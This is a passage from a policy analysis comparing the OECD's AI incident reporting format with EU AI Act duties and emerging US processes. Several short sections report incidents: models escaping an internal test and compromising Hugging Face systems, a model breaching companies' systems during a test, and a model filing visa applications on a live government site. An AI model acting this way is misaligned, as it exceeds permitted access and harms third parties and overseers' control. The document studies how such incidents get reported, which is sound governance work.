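The OECD launched a second version in late May 2026. Several questions now combine tick boxes with free text, much like the 29 criteria, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one carries it out. The new version is simpler for small companies, covers organisations that deploy AI as well as those that build it, and includes questions about AI agents. Organisations submitted 31 reports under it between June and September, and the OECD will use reports submitted by 15 January 2027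 for a longer analysis.

The new format can show how organisations assess the risks of agents. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents, and 20 of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessments that cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach, as well as the model. This is useful to know because an agent with access to a company's payments can do damage that the same model couldn't do in a chat window.

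These numbers come from organisations that chose to report and described their own practices. A company with poor controls has little reason to volunteer a report, so the proportion of all AI companies that assess agents this carefully may well be lower than eight in 26.

### Putting the two together

The Australian breach is a good test of whether the OECD's two collections can be used together. The monitor tags the OpenAI agent as highly autonomous and the harms as reputational and public-interest, but its summary doesn't explain how the agent got into the website or which safeguards failed. A company's answers to the questionnaire might describe its safeguards, and a researcher could compare those answers with the monitor's records to see whether companies that report strong controls have fewer incidents. But the monitor doesn't tag incidents by company, so the researcher would first have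 to extract the names from thousands of summaries.

Perset and colleagues recognised in 2025 that it would help to understand how the common reporting framework aligns with the G7 one, but no published work appears to have mapped the G7 questionnaire against the common framework's 29 criteria. The closest is a June 2026 comparison by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, of version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the EU's rules. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of these align strongly or partially. That is about 46% of all the questions.

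A mapping against the 29 criteria would probably show less overlap, because the questionnaire describes an organisation, including its staff training, while the criteria describe an event, including its severity. The two could still share a few fields, such as the organisation, the system and the action taken after an incident.

The questionnaire could connect the two channels more directly by asking companies to attach reports of their incidents from the past year, using the 29 criteria. Many would decline, since participation is voluntary and the answers are public. But even a few reports would be valuable, because companies could fill in the fields on models and training data.

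## How the format fits the EU AI Act and other binding duties

The OECD can't require anyone to report an AI incident, but the EU AI Act imposes reporting duties on two groups of providers. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. The first group provides high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The second provides general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general models.

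### Deadlines

Article 73 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which affects people's collective interests in several EU countries. The provider must send the report to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator of products on sale, in the country where the incident happened.

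These are maximum time limits. A provider must report as soon as it finds a likely causal link, and it can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might obscure the causes.

The duty for general-purpose models is in Article 55(1)(c). As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it, providers must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act gives no number of days, but the code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets limits for the first report:

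- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights

Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. The form's fields follow the information the code requires, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for failing to report under the Act at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

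### What applies now

The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it since August 2026.

For high-risk systems, Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk start later. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the high-risk rules. The delay covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include the classification rules, so it does not affect Article 73, which is in Chapter IX. The classification rules start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

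Until then, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates as the start of the reporting duty. The duty will probably work that way in practice, but the EU could have removed the doubt by explicitly postponing Article 73.

If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after its design changes significantly. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A bank could keep using a 2026 credit-scoring system for years without its provider having to report anything under Article 73.

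The Commission's guidance doesn't seem to be final either. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft after the 2026 amendments.

Those amendments also made parts of the draft outdated. The draft treats machinery as subject to Article 73, but the EU has since moved machinery out of that article's scope and told the Commission to write equivalent rules into machinery law. A company that makes both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model underneath it will now usually report to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

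### How close are the definitions?

According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, EU incident monitoring seeks to align with the OECD's framework "wherever possible". The table shows how closely the two align.

| | Common reporting framework | Article 73, as the draft interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, at any severity | Serious incidents only, and no separate category for communities |
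| Hazards | Included | Left out |
| Causation | Direct or indirect, with six kinds of link | Direct or indirect, if the harm would not have happened without the fault |
| User error | Included | Left out if the error was unexpected |
| Who reports | Anyone | The provider, or the deployer if it can't reach the provider |
| Deadline | None | 15, 10 or 2 days |
| Recipient | Any authority that adopts the format | A national authority, or the AI Office for some systems |

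The two definitions of a serious incident are very similar, and both require a disruption of infrastructure to be serious and irreversible. The draft is more specific about what "serious" means. For example, harm to health is serious if it puts someone in hospital, and damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price. An agency that adopted the OECD's severity scale could borrow these tests.

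The OECD and the Commission define "incident" differently, though. For the OECD, an incident involves actual harm. The Commission's draft defines it as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, such as a misclassification or downtime, which becomes a serious incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms. If a hiring tool misread a CV and a recruiter corrected the mistake, the Commission would call this an incident, while the OECD would call it a hazard at most.

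The Louisiana wrongful arrest shows how much the draft narrows the duty to report rights violations. The Act covers infringements of EU law protecting fundamental rights and, unlike the OECD definition, doesn't require them to be serious. But the draft limits reports to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as a biometric system that *frequently* misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. If the arrest had happened in France under these rules, one man's six days in jail might not have had to be reported. That threshold fits poorly with the draft's first stated aim, an early warning system for harmful patterns, because regulators find patterns by collecting single cases.

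The exclusion for user error loses information in a similar way. The draft's idea of indirect causation covers a doctor who follows an AI system's wrong reading of a scan, since the fault began with the system. It probably doesn't cover a nurse who misreads a correct result, if nobody could have expected the mistake. That is reasonable in a law about providers' responsibilities, but if forty nurses misread the same screen, the screen is probably the cause. By the time the error counts as foreseeable, the first few cases will have gone unreported.

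Other EU laws account for the biggest gaps. Article 73 requires providers of AI in medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights, so a death after a misread scan would normally be reported to the device regulators instead. The draft applies the same limit to AI that helps run water, gas and electricity supplies, because other laws already require operators to report disruptions. In the earlier waterworks example, even the death from too much chlorine would probably fall outside Article 73.

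These limits make sense because they save companies from reporting the same event twice. But anyone who wants to count deaths involving AI in the EU will have to combine records from several reporting schemes. A few shared fields, starting with the OECD's question about how the AI system relates to the incident, would be more useful in the other schemes than in the AI Act's own form, where every report is already about AI.

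### The Commission's forms and the 29 criteria

The next table compares the 29 criteria with the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), the draft form for Article 73. The last column uses the code of practice's list of information, on which the Commission based its form for general-purpose models.

| Criterion | High-risk form | General-purpose models |
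|---|---|---|
| 1. Title | No | No |
| 2. Description | Yes | Yes, as a chain of events |
| 3. Link between system and incident | Free text on likely causes | Free text, with a root cause analysis |
| 4. Submitter | Yes | Not listed, but always the provider |
| 5. Date | Yes | Start and end |
| 6. Country | Yes | No |
| 7. Supporting material | No | A description of it |
| 8. Name and version | Yes | The model involved |
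| 9. Developer or deployer | Provider, and the deployer if it reports | Not listed, but always the provider |
| 10. Severity | No scale | No scale |
| 11. Harm type | List | Free text |
| 12. Quantity of harm | Number of users affected | Only as part of the harm |
| 13. Unintended or wrongful use | No | Circumvented safeguards |
| 14. Affected stakeholders | No | Yes |
| 15. Human rights | An option under harm type | Only as part of the harm |
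| 19. Critical infrastructure | Two options under harm type | Only as part of the harm |
| 22. Link to the model | No | Yes, including its outputs |
| 25. Task | Free text on intended purpose | No |
| 27. Action taken | Yes | Yes |
| 28. Steps to reproduce | No | The inputs used |
| 29. Anything else | Yes | Related patterns, such as near misses |
| 16–18, 20, 21, 23, 24 and 26 (including industry, training data and autonomy) | No | No |

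The high-risk form clearly matches eight criteria and partly matches six. It lacks three of the seven mandatory criteria: the title, the supporting material and the severity. Software could easily fill in two of these by writing a title from the description and labelling every report "serious incident", since providers don't have to report anything less serious.

The missing detail about the AI is harder to make up for. The high-risk form has fields for a serial number, a lot number and a firmware version, but none for autonomy, training data or the interaction of several systems. Its "Model" field comes just before the catalogue number and evidently means the product's model. A program that matched the two formats by field name would therefore put a product code where the OECD wants information about an AI model.

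The high-risk form, in turn, has several things that the 29 criteria lack. Each report gets a reference number and a label such as initial, follow-up or final, which would have helped with the duplicate records of the Louisiana arrest. The provider also describes root causes and names any other authority that already has a report. The form also carries a note that submitting it is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. Any government that adopts the OECD format for companies should copy that note, because a company's lawyers may otherwise be reluctant to tick "direct cause".

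The EU and the OECD share much of their vocabulary, and a program could translate many of the basic facts from one format to the other. They overlap much less in which events they cover. Suppose two countries each have 200 hazards, 90 minor incidents and ten serious ones in a year. If the first country collects reports of everything and the second only of serious incidents, the first will have 300 reports and the second ten, even if both fill in identical fields. A careless reader will then think the second country is 30 times safer.

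### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI notified the EU authorities. California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting under the state's own law, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

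Lawyers disagree about how far the EU duty covers models still in testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the duties apply only to models on the market, which leaves a gap for those in testing. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies against relying on this gap, since the Act may still cover models they never release publicly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

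*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google model got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, and that Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents. Companies test models before releasing them, so a reporting duty that began only at release would not cover many of the accidents that testing causes.

The OECD's definitions handle this better because they include development and near misses. GovAI's first two recommendations are that mandatory reporting should cover near misses, and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. A government that adopted the OECD's definitions along with its fields would already have done much of what GovAI recommends here, but it would still have to make them legally binding.

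A common format could also have saved the Commission some work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. If the companies had reported every incident with a date and a country, officials could have answered the first two questions by counting. The code's list doesn't include the country, and the OECD makes both fields optional, which is another argument for making them mandatory. OpenAI could also have sent the same record to California, where officials could have compared it with later cases even if the law did not require a report.

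But no set of reporting fields would have changed California's threshold, settled whether the EU's duty covers unreleased models, or produced an independent investigation. GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require independent investigations or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The lack of independent investigation is a serious weakness, because a company that reports its own failure chooses what to look into and how to describe it. GovAI's other proposals include rules on which data developers must preserve, legal protection for those who report early and candidly, and checks that developers carry out their fixes. Governments would need laws or agreements with companies to put these proposals into effect, whatever reporting form they use.

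### The United States and other governments

The US federal government began to set up its own process in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the incident that prompted this. During a test, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but it filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the live State Department website instead. The department processed none of them. A White House task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way for them to do so. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

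The visa applications show why definitions matter. Since nobody seems to have been harmed, the OECD would probably class them as a hazard, and the EU's duty for high-risk systems doesn't cover hazards. The White House's demand appears to include hazards, but it needs a process to carry it out. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

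The Commission's draft comes closest to official adoption of the OECD's work, though it aims for alignment and does not use the 29 criteria as its form. No other government or standards body seems to have announced that it uses or has tested the criteria, though an agency could be trying them out privately. Until recently, few binding schemes existed that could have used them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counted only two jurisdictions, China and the EU, with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025. It also found that researchers' proposals for such schemes differ, and sometimes conflict, in their design and goals. A government has to settle those questions before it can choose the fields for its reporting form.

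The American process may be the best current opportunity for the OECD format, because Michael's team can still choose the fields for its reports. But if the Department of War keeps those reports to itself, matching fields will help American officials read European reports, while Europeans will learn little from the American ones.
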